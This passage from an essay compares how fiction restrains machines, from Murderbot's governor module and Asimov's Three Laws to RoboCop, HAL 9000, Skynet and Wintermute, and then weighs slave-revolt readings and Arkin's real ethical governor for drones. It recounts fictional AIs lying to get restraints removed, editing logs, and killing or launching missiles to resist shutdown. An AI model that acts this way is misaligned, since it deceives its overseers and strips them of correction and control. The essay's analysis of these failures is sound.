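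The best evidence that Murderbot can be trusted comes after the team has decided to trust it. In the novella, Murderbot goes to GrayCris and pretends to bargain for its own freedom while the team breaks into GrayCris's HubSystem to set off the emergency beacon. It could have made a real bargain, but it follows the plan and nearly dies shielding Mensah from the beacon's launch. The explanation for Ganaka Pit comes only in the next book, after Mensah has bought Murderbot and it has slipped away on a cargo ship.

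### Generalising from Murderbot

Readers have more information than Mensah's team, but nearly all of it comes from Murderbot. *All Systems Red* is written as a message to Mensah, its favourite human, so the account may be biased. Yet Murderbot's errors mostly make it sound worse than it is. In both of its theories about the killings at Ganaka Pit, a defective or murderous SecUnit was to blame, but a rival mine had caused them. After the animal attack, it learns only from the recording that it had asked the frightened Dr. Volescu whether he had children, because it "hadn't been listening" to itself at the time. A safety inspector who relied on Murderbot's description of itself would have scrapped it, and the logs would not have been a reliable alternative because Murderbot edits them.

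Murderbot is also only one SecUnit. It remarks that rogue SecUnits are not exactly known for lying low, but nobody would know about a rogue that stayed hidden, as Murderbot did for four years. The Corporation Rim judges rogues by the ones people noticed, usually because someone had died. Readers know about one that watches soap operas because Wells chose to write about it. They can fairly conclude that a SecUnit may lose its restraint without turning violent, and may turn violent with the restraint still in place. Neither the Rim nor the reader knows how often a freed SecUnit would start killing.

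Sympathy for Murderbot makes this easy to forget. Paste's *Let My Machine Talk to Me* quotes Murderbot on the terror of "having a thing in your head that kills you", and suggests that readers may think of parents, bosses or bullies. Anderson (2024), in *I Don't Want to Be Human*, compares the module to masking, the effort autistic people make to hide their traits, and uses this to help explain why neurodivergent readers love the series. Both are good readings of the books, but someone who sees the module as a picture of their own life will naturally want it gone, and is not asking whether the next SecUnit would be safe without one.

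Murderbot makes a similar leap near the end of *Artificial Condition*, when it disables the governor module of Tlacey's ComfortUnit, which has wanted to kill its owner and may want to kill others. Murderbot says it did this for the four ComfortUnits that died at Ganaka Pit trying to save everyone. Slocombe and Dennis call the analogy illogical, since the courage of those four is no evidence of how this one will behave. Murderbot tells the ComfortUnit not to hurt anyone on the transit ring but has no way to enforce the order.

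## Other ways fiction controls its machines

Few fictional machines carry an internal device that hurts them, as Murderbot's governor module does. Other well-known stories restrain their machines with built-in laws, secret orders, a short lifespan, a bolt on the chest, an international police force or a plug that somebody tries to pull. Many of the machines are guards, police or soldiers, so the reason for restraining them is obvious. The stories differ in who controls the restraint and what goes wrong with it, though in one of the oldest nobody breaks it.

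### Asimov's Three Laws and "Runaround"

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of robots that turned on their makers, so he built rules into the brains of his own. The Three Laws of Robotics are, in paraphrase:

1. A robot may not harm a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

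*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the story that first set out the Laws in full, shows how ranking them can fail to settle a conflict. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have been on Mercury for twelve hours and need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back, and radio signals show it circling the pool. When the engineers ride out to it, they find it staggering and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. It thinks they want to play a game.

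Powell works out that each Law acts in the robot's brain as a pressure that varies in strength. Carbon monoxide in the volcanic gas near the pool corrodes iron, and Speedy is mostly iron. Speedy is also "as expensive as a battleship", so its manufacturer had strengthened its Third Law to make it unusually wary of danger. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order casually, which left the Second Law weak.

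A little notation makes the result easier to see. Let *O* be the strength of the order and *D*(*r*) the strength of the urge to retreat at distance *r* from the pool, where the danger increases as the robot gets closer. Speedy advances while *O* is greater than *D*(*r*) and backs away while it is smaller, so it settles at the distance *r*\* where

*D*(*r*\*) = *O*.

If the order had been urgent, Speedy's drive to obey would have exceeded its drive to protect itself all the way to the pool, and it would have fetched the selenium despite the gas. The casual order weakened the first drive and the manufacturer's adjustment strengthened the second, so the two became equal at some distance from the pool. This balance fixes Speedy's distance from the pool but not its position on the circle, so it can keep circling until its joints wear out.

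Speedy can no longer be corrected with a better order. When Powell shouts at it to come back, it answers with more lines from comic opera. Powell guesses that the balance has disrupted half the pathways in its brain, so one careless instruction has also cut off the normal way of correcting it.

Donovan then suggests increasing the danger to Speedy instead. The engineers have their mounts throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, near the robot. Speedy retreats, but returns to its circle once the gas drifts away. The attempt moves *r*\* outward for only a few minutes and takes several hours. Powell realises that adjusting the two weaker Laws can only "change the position of balance."

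He therefore uses the First Law. He walks into the sunlight until he has gone too far to get back alive, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. The engineers then send it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

Speedy gets stuck between two duties, to obey and to protect itself, without being hacked or rebelling. Slocombe and Dennis call the Laws "prohibitive", which suits the ban on harming people but not this conflict. A monitor that looked only for forbidden acts would not have detected it. The First Law, the strongest safeguard, might have prevented the problem, since the engineers will die without the selenium. But Donovan mentioned only that they needed some, not that their lives depended on it, so the First Law had no effect.

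The robots that the engineers ride have a cruder safeguard. They are ten years old and cannot move without a human on their shoulders, a restriction their makers added to reassure a public that wanted to ban robots. On Mercury, this means a person has to go out into lethal sunlight whenever one of these robots does. When Powell is in danger, his mount breaks the rule and comes after him alone. He orders it to stop because he needs Speedy to rescue him, but the First Law makes it keep coming, even though he understands the situation better than it does.

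### RoboCop's fourth directive and ED-209

Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987) has two police machines made by Omni Consumer Products, a corporation that runs Detroit's police under contract. ED-209 is a large walking robot with a cannon on each side. At a board meeting, the executive Dick Jones demonstrates how it disarms a suspect. A junior colleague points a pistol at it as instructed and drops the gun when ED-209 orders him to. ED-209 does not register this and shoots him dead.

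ED-209's rule, to use force on an armed suspect who will not give up a weapon, is reasonable for a police officer. It fails because ED-209 misreads the situation and the people in the room cannot correct it in time. Like the company that rents out Murderbot, Jones puts profit first. He later explains that he had a guaranteed sale to the military, with years of spare parts to follow, and did not care whether ED-209 worked.

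The failure lets a rival executive promote RoboCop, a cyborg made from the body of a murdered officer, Alex Murphy. RoboCop's three public directives are to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A fourth, classified directive prevents him from acting against a senior executive of the company. He learns this only when he tries to arrest Jones for helping a known criminal and his body shuts down. Jones then admits that he had the rival executive killed.

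RoboCop's fourth directive works as intended, and as a result Jones, an executive and a murderer, goes free. It is unpublished and outranks the other three, so anyone who read the published list would have had a false idea of what RoboCop would do. RoboCop never breaks the directive. When Jones takes the chairman hostage at the end, the chairman fires him, which removes his protection and allows RoboCop to shoot him. The directive still protects everyone else on the board, though audiences tend to remember the ending as a triumph.

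### HAL 9000's orders

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. The two astronauts who are awake go where HAL cannot hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. The survivor, Dave Bowman, climbs back into the ship and removes HAL's memory modules.

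The film barely explains why HAL did this. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, explained it in his novel of the same name and again in its sequel. HAL's designers had built it to process information without distorting or hiding it. The mission's planners then ordered it to conceal the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and his crewmate. Like Speedy, HAL could not fully obey both of its instructions, and it began to make mistakes.

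HAL's conflicting orders do not fully explain the murders in *2001*. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of film robots, cites the film as a case of a machine that sees killing certain humans as a step towards its own survival. The order to keep the mission's purpose secret explains HAL's false fault report, and the threat of disconnection explains the killings. A viewer who has seen only the film will probably remember the threat, because it happens on screen, while the planners who gave the order are on Earth and never face HAL.

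Disconnection does work in the end, but only because Bowman can reach the hardware and HAL cannot stop him from pulling it out.

### A short life and a removable bolt

The replicants in Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) are artificial people that the Tyrell Corporation manufactures for work on other planets, including combat. The designers expected the latest models to develop their own emotions after a few years, so they gave them a four-year lifespan. The limit works without a supervisor or orders, and a replicant cannot hack it. Roy Batty, a combat model, comes to Earth and demands more life from his maker, Tyrell, then kills him after Tyrell explains that every method of altering a finished replicant has proved fatal.

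The lifespan limit works, and Batty dies more or less on schedule. The designers' mistake was to assume that a replicant with little time left would be safe. His short lifespan is the reason Batty comes to Earth, and once he knows that nobody can extend it, no further threat can deter him. The limit also did nothing to make him spend his last minutes saving Deckard, the policeman who has been trying to kill him.

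The restraining bolt in *Star Wars* (George Lucas, 1977) is a small device that a droid's owner attaches to the outside of its body to stop it from wandering off. Scrap traders fit one to the droid R2-D2, then sell the droid to a farmer. While the farmer's nephew, Luke Skywalker, is cleaning R2-D2, it plays him a fragment of a message from a princess and says, through another droid, that the bolt is interfering with the rest. Luke decides that R2-D2 is too small to run away and removes the bolt. The message disappears, and R2-D2 runs away soon afterwards.

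In *Star Wars*, R2-D2 gets its restraining bolt removed by lying to Luke Skywalker, who has the tool. Few viewers mind, because the droid is trying to help Princess Leia, but the same trick would be sinister coming from HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Wintermute's locks and Skynet's plug

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) has the most elaborate controls of the group. A family company owns an AI called Wintermute, which wants to merge with a second AI and become something greater. The law forbids this, and police from an agency called the Turing Registry enforce it. The hardware keeps the two AIs apart, and each is wired to a device that can destroy it. The merger also requires a person to speak a password at a particular terminal in the family's home, and Wintermute cannot know the word.

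A different party controls each barrier, which should make them harder to defeat together. Wintermute gets past them by using people. It recruits a hacker, Case, through a former soldier whose personality it has rebuilt, and it kills the Turing agents who arrest him. In the end a member of the family speaks the password. Case cooperates partly because his employer has planted slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his arteries, so an AI under restraint is controlling a human with something much like a governor module.

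In *Neuromancer*, even Wintermute's wish to be free came from a person. The matriarch of the family that owns it commissioned both AIs and built into Wintermute the compulsion to unite with the other. The Turing police consider Wintermute rogue, but it is carrying out her plan after her death.

Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, has almost no restraint to overcome. James Cameron's first film (1984) reveals little except that a defence computer decided humans were a threat. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the American military gives Skynet control of its strategic weapons. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet already controls the nuclear missiles and fires them at Russia, knowing that the Russian response will kill its operators.

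In the sequel, human fighters have captured one of Skynet's killer machines, a Terminator, and reprogrammed it to protect and obey a boy called John Connor. When he forbids it to kill anyone, it shoots a guard in the legs and says the man will live.

### The controls compared

| Work and machine | Where the limit sits | Who holds it | How it fails | Whose side the audience takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
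| "Runaround": Speedy | In the robot's brain | The manufacturer sets the strengths and users give orders | A weak order balances a strengthened drive for self-preservation | The engineers', with some affection for Speedy |
| *RoboCop*: ED-209 | In its programming | The corporation | It does not register that a man has dropped his gun | The victim's |
| *RoboCop*: RoboCop | In a secret directive | The corporation's executives | It works, and shields a murderer | RoboCop's |
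| *2001*: HAL 9000 | In its design and orders, with a manual disconnect | Mission planners hold the orders and the crew can disconnect it | A secret order conflicts with its basic design, and it then resists disconnection | Bowman's, until HAL begs him to stop |
| *Blade Runner*: replicants | In their biology | Nobody, once Tyrell has made them | It works, and gives them a motive to attack their maker | Deckard's at first, then increasingly Batty's |
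| *Star Wars*: R2-D2 | On the outside of its body | Whoever owns the droid | The droid tricks its owner's nephew into removing it | R2-D2's |
| *Neuromancer*: Wintermute | In law, hardware and a password | The Turing police and the owning family | The AI recruits, coerces and kills people to get past each barrier | Case's, with the AI's motives in doubt |
| *Terminator 2*: Skynet | In an off switch | Its military operators | They use it after giving the machine nuclear weapons | The humans' |

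In this small selection, control does not always fail, and when it does, the cause is not always a machine that wants to be free. Batty, R2-D2, Wintermute, HAL and Skynet all try to defeat a control, though Batty never succeeds, and R2-D2 and Wintermute need a human's help. The directive in *RoboCop* and the limited lifespan in *Blade Runner* work as their designers intended, but people still die. Speedy and ED-209 do not want to escape.

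The audience's loyalty also depends little on how dangerous the machine is. Viewers sympathize with Batty at the end of the film even though he murders several people, while Speedy is merely a nuisance who hurts nobody. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), an article on a study of AI films, similarly reports that AI is evil in films about a threat and good in films about liberation, while films about relationships are more ambivalent. A viewer who knows which kind of film is playing can therefore usually tell whether to hope that the restraint holds.

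### How typical these machines are

Famous examples are a poor guide to a genre because people remember them for being striking. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) tried to map the genre more systematically in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They worked with seven specialists from Japan's association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, to assemble 115 fictional AIs from 1912 to 2019. Most came from novels, and nearly all from Japan or the United States. The researchers scored each AI on qualities such as consciousness, language, learning and resemblance to a human, then used statistical clustering to group those with similar scores.

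The analysis produced four types:

- Human-type AIs, such as several of Asimov's robots, were the largest group, with 46. Their commonest job was housework.
- Buddy-type AIs, with 26, are conscious helpers that usually look like vehicles or equipment. HAL is one, and military work was the commonest job.
- Infrastructure-type AIs, with 25, are highly networked and often run facilities. Skynet and Wintermute belong here, and the earliest example dates from 1970.
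- Machine-type AIs, with 18, are unintelligent automatic devices whose inflexibility often does harm.

Osawa and colleagues note that buddy-type AIs sometimes go out of control because human orders put them in a dilemma, which is how Clarke explained HAL's behavior. They also trace the fear of an uncontrollable, inflexible machine back to the golem of Jewish folklore, an artificial servant that escapes its maker's control.

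Infrastructure-type AIs scored surprisingly high on friendliness, averaging 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the human type. Skynet belongs to this group but is evidently not typical of it. Buddy-type AIs averaged 0.56. Scores varied widely within each group, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so they don't show that infrastructure-type AIs are friendlier than buddy-type ones.

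The study's selection method is sensible for mapping the range of ideas, but it cannot show how common any portrayal is. The specialists chose works for their variety, influence and originality, and where several AIs were alike they kept only the first, so Skynet and a hundred imitations would count as one. The closest thing to a measure of control was each AI's independence from humans, but the researchers decided that this did not suit a numerical scale.

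Saffari and colleagues chose films mainly for their current popularity, so their sample is closer to what audiences watch. They examined 134 films with 108 distinct robots, counting each franchise's recurring robots once. Of the 59 robots in servant or assistant roles, 49 were considerably loyal to their owners. A separate category, the "Freedman", accounts for about 15 per cent and covers robots that begin in service and leave it during the story. If the 59 exclude these, the loyalty figure overstates how loyal servant robots are, because some of those most likely to defect are counted separately. The films were mostly American or Western European, and the survey left out Japanese animation.

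Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article on a data blog, covers far more films in much less depth. It uses a model trained to classify any AI character in over 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries as friend or foe. AI was villainous about half the time, and this had hardly changed in seventy years. *Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) found a similar split in 34 films and franchises, where robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent and destructive, with the sociable ones slightly more common.

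These results seem to conflict with the impression that screen robots nearly always revolt. RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* (2024) calls AIs breaking through their programming the most familiar trope in AI film. The trope may well be the most familiar without being the most frequent, since viewers easily forget a loyal robot in the background of a space adventure. The counts also measure different things, because a loyal robot can be a villain if its owner is one, and a disloyal robot can be the hero.

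In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) derive four representations of AI from the synopses of 113 films, based on whether the AI appears as an individual or a system and whether it is for or against humanity. Friend-or-foe counts miss the first distinction. ED-209 and Skynet are both hostile to people, but switching off one ED-209 would still leave a police force. Skynet is the defence system, so switching it off means giving up whatever it runs.

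Friendliness, loyalty and villainy describe how a machine behaves, not why a control failed. The claim that fiction writers favor certain failures therefore rests on reading the stories, which risks picking only those that support it.

### Why drama prefers a revolt

The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrowed its title and the Three Laws from Asimov's collection, which includes "Runaround". In the film, a central computer called VIKI decides that humans are a danger to themselves and that the First Law requires it to take over. Its robots order people indoors and attack those who resist, and the hero has to fight his way to VIKI to destroy it. The Laws still fail through interpretation, as they often do in Asimov, but the result is an uprising with a leader, which suits a big-budget thriller better than the robot circling in "Runaround".

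An uprising gives the story an opponent who has a purpose and can talk, plan and lose. It also makes the failure happen at a definite moment that an audience can see. The fault behind HAL's behaviour is an order that somebody gave months earlier in an office. Kubrick leaves that order almost entirely off screen and shows an astronaut locked outside his ship, which works much better on film.

Audiences are also more likely to care about a machine's restraint if the machine has a mind. R2-D2's restraining bolt matters because R2-D2 wants to leave. If a machine has no wishes, a limit on it is just a setting, and a technician can repair it when it fails. This favours stories about conscious machines that want something, whether the writer intends them as monsters or victims. ED-209 doesn't have much of a mind, but its big scene is only a few minutes of black comedy, and the rest of the film relies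 on RoboCop.

Writers can also make control look simpler than it would be in practice. A single directive or plug is easy to explain and easy to remove, and the audience can follow what its removal means. *Neuromancer* uses several barriers at once, but its characters have a whole novel to get past them, and a heist plot keeps the barriers interesting.

A quiet failure can work in a story if the writer creates excitement in other ways. In Asimov's "Runaround", the tension comes from heat and a deadline. Two engineers will slowly roast if their selenium does not arrive, and their suits protect them for only twenty minutes in the sun. The malfunctioning robot also sings, and Asimov makes its fault a puzzle that the reader can try to solve before Powell, one of the engineers, does.

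## Machine rebellion as slave revolt

In most stories about machines that break loose, the restraint is a safeguard and its failure is a disaster. Some writers think the restraint itself is wrong and the machine is entitled to escape it. On this reading, Murderbot's hack is an escape from slavery, and the company's loss of control deserves no more sympathy than a slave-owner's. The idea dates back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play R.U.R., which introduced the word "robot".

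### R.U.R.

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", is set in a factory that makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh. They are closer to Wells's constructs than to her bots. The word comes from *robota*, which *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, an essay on robot stories and slavery, translates as unpaid labour. Serfs owed this labour to their lords. English writers often say *robota* means "slave", which is close but inexact.

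Domin, who runs the factory, tells a visitor, Helena, that a working machine "must not play the piano, must not feel happy", just as a petrol engine should not have tassels. Helena has come to argue for the robots' liberation, but finds that they have no interest in it and do not mind dying. Now and then one throws down its work and grinds its teeth, which the managers consider a defect and Helena considers a sign of a soul. Robots that feel no pain also keep damaging themselves, so the factory's Dr. Gall is developing nerves that will let them feel it, purely to protect the goods. Čapek was thus describing pain as a component for industrial robots in 1920, 97 years before the governor module.

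Helena later persuades Gall to make some of the robots more like people. By then governments are using armed robots as soldiers, and human fertility is falling worldwide. In a manifesto quoted in Seton Hill University's *RUR*, a guide to the play, one of the modified robots orders robots to exterminate the human race and adds, "Work must not cease!" Domin hopes to exchange the robot-making formula for his staff's safety, but Helena has burned it. The robots spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

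Domin's original robots wanted nothing, so it is hard to say what freedom would have given them. The case for calling them slaves gets much stronger once Gall gives some of them desires and the factory keeps selling robots as before. Čapek does not make the revolt noble, though, because the robots kill people who never owned one. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek objected to how much attention his robots were getting. He wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots," according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

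### Leckie on slaves as villains

The American novelist Ann Leckie, whose best-known trilogy follows an enslaved AI seeking revenge, thinks nearly every fictional robot uprising since Čapek's *R.U.R.* has copied it. She explained why this worries her in a guest-of-honour speech at a science fiction convention, later posted as *Vericon 2016 GoH Speech* (Leckie, 2017). She argued that people assume a clever machine would think as they do, so their ideas about dangerous AI are really ideas about dangerous people. In her view, *R.U.R.* has led them to picture those people as slaves who outnumber their owners.

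Leckie considers this a bad basis for predictions about AI and a worse one for dealing with people. She describes being stranded with a flat tyre in the middle of the night, as a young white woman in a poor, mostly black neighbourhood. People offered to change the tyre, petrol station staff let her into the locked cashier's cubicle to phone for help, and customers kept asking whether she was all right. She had expected hostility, and she blames the story that oppressed people will treat others as they were treated if they get the chance. She thinks the same story plays a part when a homeowner or police officer shoots a black person who posed no threat.

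Wells later quoted a blunter statement by Leckie, which the blog post *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024) reproduces. Leckie called the AI takeover plot "essentially a slave revolt story" that makes the slaves into immensely strong villains, and said it reinforces the idea that oppressed people who want justice threaten everyone's existence.

This argument concerns harm to humans, so it holds even if no AI is ever a person. But it does require robot stories to strengthen the fear of revolt, and Leckie's night at the petrol station cannot establish that. White Americans feared slave revolts long before robot stories existed, so the fear may have shaped the stories without growing much because of them. Leckie asks writers only to notice when they are using the plot, not to give it up.

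### Wells on guilt

Wells took up the theme in her 2024 Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University, which Liptak quotes in *Machine revolt*. She says that Čapek plainly opposed enslaving sentient beings, but that many later writers suggest it is somehow fine if humans made the being to serve them. In these stories, she says, the machine objects, goes on a murderous rampage, and is defeated by brave humans. She repeats the point in her New Scientist essay, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, and adds that the rampage is then used to justify the enslavement. The reasoning is circular, because the owners keep the machine enslaved in case it turns violent, then treat its violence against them as proof that they were right.

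Martha Wells was also annoyed with her readers. *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy* (Grossberg, 2025) quotes her surprise that many of them took *All Systems Red* for a cute robot story, when she thought she was writing about "slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy". One reviewer of *Artificial Condition* wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it, although the book includes a ComfortUnit, an enslaved construct made for sex.

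In the New Scientist essay, Wells explains why everyone in her books expects a freed SecUnit to start killing: "This belief has more to do with guilt than any other factor." The owners know at some level that it is wrong to treat sentient constructs as disposable tools. They also know they would want revenge if someone did it to them, so they expect the constructs to want it too.

Guilt is a plausible explanation for the owners' fear of revolt, but the fear could still be justified. The owners are guessing how a construct feels from how they would feel in its place, and the guess has some basis because constructs have human neural tissue. Tlacey's ComfortUnit, for example, did want to kill her. The fear also has another possible source in the books, since miners tell stories about the massacre at Ganaka Pit without knowing that sabotage caused it.

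Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, says in the podcast episode *The Robot Uprising* (Molinsky) that American robot stories generally follow the stages of a slave narrative: an introduction, the suffering, the household, a moment of enlightenment, the wish for freedom, and a plan to escape or to destroy the master. His example is the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a father tells his daughters that the new robot is property but that they must treat it as a person. Hampton compares this with slave-owning households that denied their slaves' humanity while depending on it. The company in Wells's books similarly classes SecUnits as equipment while relying on their human judgement.

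### What the argument assumes

The moral reading of Murderbot's escape depends on three premises.

1. The controlled being is a person, with interests of its own.
2. The control works by force, against those interests and for somebody else's benefit.
3. Nobody may treat a person this way, whatever the person is made of and whoever made it.

If all three premises are true, the control is wrong and the being may escape from it. Wells's readers accept the first almost without noticing, because they follow Murderbot's thoughts throughout the series. Wells told Rivera that corporations avoid the word "slavery" by pointing out that constructs are not human, when "they may not be human, but they are people". The module's penalties establish the second premise. The third is that making something does not always give the maker a right to own it, which parents readily accept about their children.

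The conclusion justifies only the escape. It does not excuse everything the being does while escaping or predict how it will behave afterwards. The robots in *R.U.R.* may have had a genuine grievance, but they still wiped out humanity.

Wells does not apply the argument to current products. When Scientific American asked her in 2025 whether large language models should count as people, she replied, "Murderbot is a machine intelligence, and ChatGPT is not." She called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and said that these systems have no sentient individual intelligence. On her view, the limits on a chatbot are nothing like a governor module, because there is nobody for them to hurt. Her answer does not separate how capable the models are from whether they have a mind. They have become far more capable since, but that does not settle whether they have interests, which is what her argument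 depends on.

She had already told Rivera that when a system without sentience does harm, whoever programmed it or decided not to test it fully is responsible. Her example was a driverless car that hit someone who had a bicycle. She leaned toward the same answer even for a sentient being that somebody has to program.

In the same interview she predicted that people would keep finding reasons to deny that a machine with a mind is a person, for as long as they benefit from owning it. People already do this with animals. They say an animal is not a person because it cannot do some particular thing, and when they find an animal that can, they raise the bar. This is a good reason to be wary of any flat statement that a machine is only a thing, including her own.

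### Bryson's case for servants

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson thinks people err in the other direction. In the 1990s she worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a humanoid robot, a torso and head that did not function. Colleagues kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it. She recalls in Molinsky's podcast that when she answered that it wasn't plugged in, they said that if she plugged it in, it would be unethical to unplug it.

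Bryson's best-known response, *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), argues that robots should be "servants you own". She told Molinsky that she regrets the word "slaves" because people thought she was recommending cruelty to something human. She points out that people decide what robots want, either directly or by choosing how they learn, so a robot cannot mind frustration or rough handling unless somebody builds it to. She says it would be wrong to build a robot that deserved to be treated as a person, and that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. They should copy each robot's memory off site, mass-produce its body, and avoid a human shape where they can, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a robot or a person from a burning building.

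Bryson and Wells disagree less than they seem to, because Bryson's rule would forbid making a SecUnit. *R.U.R.* could almost serve as Bryson's cautionary tale. Domin sets out to make workers that want nothing, and they revolt after Gall, out of kindness, changes them.

Bryson reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 for treating anything that seems to act on intentions as an agent, because mistakenly trivialising a sentient being would be terrible. She replies that this caution also does harm. People have limited time for one another, and some will spend it on machines. Institutions will also shift blame onto machines. She compares holding a military robot responsible for a killing to blaming only the privates for the abuses at Abu Ghraib. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station where the early Sunday train fails to stop, and nobody is there to apologise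 or find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

Hampton answers that defenders of slavery also said their slaves were not human and not intelligent. When Molinsky points out that robots really aren't human, Hampton argues instead that people who get used to treating a thing as a slave will suffer for it themselves, whatever the thing feels. Like Leckie's claim, this one is about people and needs evidence about them. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, objects that a robot might be both a tool and a companion, and that insisting it is a tool hides the questions raised by its being a companion.

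A harder problem for Bryson is that her rule works only if builders can tell what they have built. She counts shaping a robot's goals indirectly as determining them, which is fair for assigning blame. But developers who train a system instead of writing out its goals sometimes get behaviour that nobody chose, so they might break her rule without knowing it.

One commenter on the blog post that quotes Leckie could see no reason except sadism to give a machine the kind of agency that makes it resent its job. In Wells's books, the resentment is an unintended effect of the machines' human tissue.

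### Readers who see people

Many readers do not think the story is about machines at all. Anderson compares the governor module to autistic masking, and the comparison may fit Murderbot's life after the hack even better than its life before. The module no longer punishes it, but it still monitors its own speech and movements to hide what it is, which it finds exhausting.

Readers saw Murderbot as autistic before Wells did. When White and White asked her in the podcast episode *Robot Bechdel Test* whether she had meant it to be autistic, she said no. That was how her own mind worked, and she had not realised it was unusual until people told her. In 2025 she told Scientific American that she probably has autism and that she learned this from writing the story. *Murderbot, an Autistic-Coded Robot Done Right* (2022), an essay by a reader who recognises the behaviour, describes Murderbot hacking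 a security camera to look at someone's face because it hates eye contact. The essayist would do the same "in a heartbeat" if they could.

Other readers see their own concerns in the governor module. Grossberg, writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, admires Murderbot as a self-owner who wants to be left alone. The society made the first four novellas a finalist for its Best Novel award. Wells told Rivera that only unrestrained capitalism could have produced such a character. These readers would disagree about many things, but they all have a human being in mind when they side with Murderbot. The first premise is true for them because the person under control is someone like themselves. Their sympathy is well founded, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a computer.

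### If the premise holds, and if it does not

If some future AI is a person, the intuition that a governor module is monstrous would be correct, even if the module worked reliably. It would not follow that all oversight is slavery. Surgeons and police officers work under inspection, keep records that others read, and can be suspended. But they are also paid, can resign, and have no device in their heads that kills them for going too far from the people they serve. An AI with interests could have a strong claim against being owned or caused pain, and a much weaker one against having its work checked.

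If the AI is not a person, limiting what it may do wrongs nobody, and audiences used to cheering when a fictional robot's restraint comes off will be misled. Getting around a restriction does not liberate such an agent, but it can let the agent delete people's files. The moral claim belongs to the people the system affects, and it is against the builders and operators, as both Wells and Bryson say.

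Most people have to form a view without knowing which case they are in, and their feelings are a poor guide. In *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, ADH (2026) remembers being indignant when a doctor in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* disputed the android Data's personhood. Watching the scenes again in a world full of AI, ADH thinks that "Pulaski has a point." Data is still as good a candidate for personhood as he was before. Wells warns that owners have a motive to see too little in a machine, but people can also see too much, as Bryson's colleagues did with an unplugged torso.

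## Fictional governors compared with real AI oversight

Engineers have designed something close to a governor module for armed drones, although it does not inflict pain. In 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described an ethical governor, a separate component that checks a robot's proposed actions against rules and can veto them. The US Army's research office funded the work. Arkin took the word "governor" from the mechanical device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

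### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's governor sits between the software that decides what the robot should do and the hardware that does it. Any proposal to fire a weapon has to pass through two parts, which Slocombe and Dennis describe as an evidential reasoner and a constraint reasoner.

The evidential reasoner turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". The constraint reasoner compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and with obligations from the rules for the mission.

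1. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.
2. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an obligation to fire, and blocks the shot if there isn't one.
3. If there is an obligation, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would do the least collateral damage. It blocks the shot if even that is too much for a target of this importance.

After a veto, the robot continues its mission. The governor alerts the human operator and sends the planning software the rule that applied, so the software can look for another plan.

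Arkin demonstrated the prototype of his ethical governor on a simulated drone. The system treated an attack as ethical if the rules people had supplied permitted it. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was classified as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it let the drone fire.

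Wells's module hurts a SecUnit that disobeys, while Arkin's governor only blocks prohibited attacks. A drone has no desire to fire, so punishment would not deter it. Arkin's governor depends on accurate perception, however, and he assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets reliably and estimate how certain each identification was. If the governor received the same mistaken report as ED-209 in *RoboCop*, that a man was still holding his gun, it would let the robot shoot.

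Arkin's design requires two people's permission to change the rules that represent the laws of war, but an operator can override some constraints. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) examines the consequences of these overrides and describes a prototype adviser on the operator's responsibility. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message to review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. The company in Wells's books also records its clients, but only to find information it can sell.

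Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense would ever use the design. He told Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and hear little back.

### Winfield's robot

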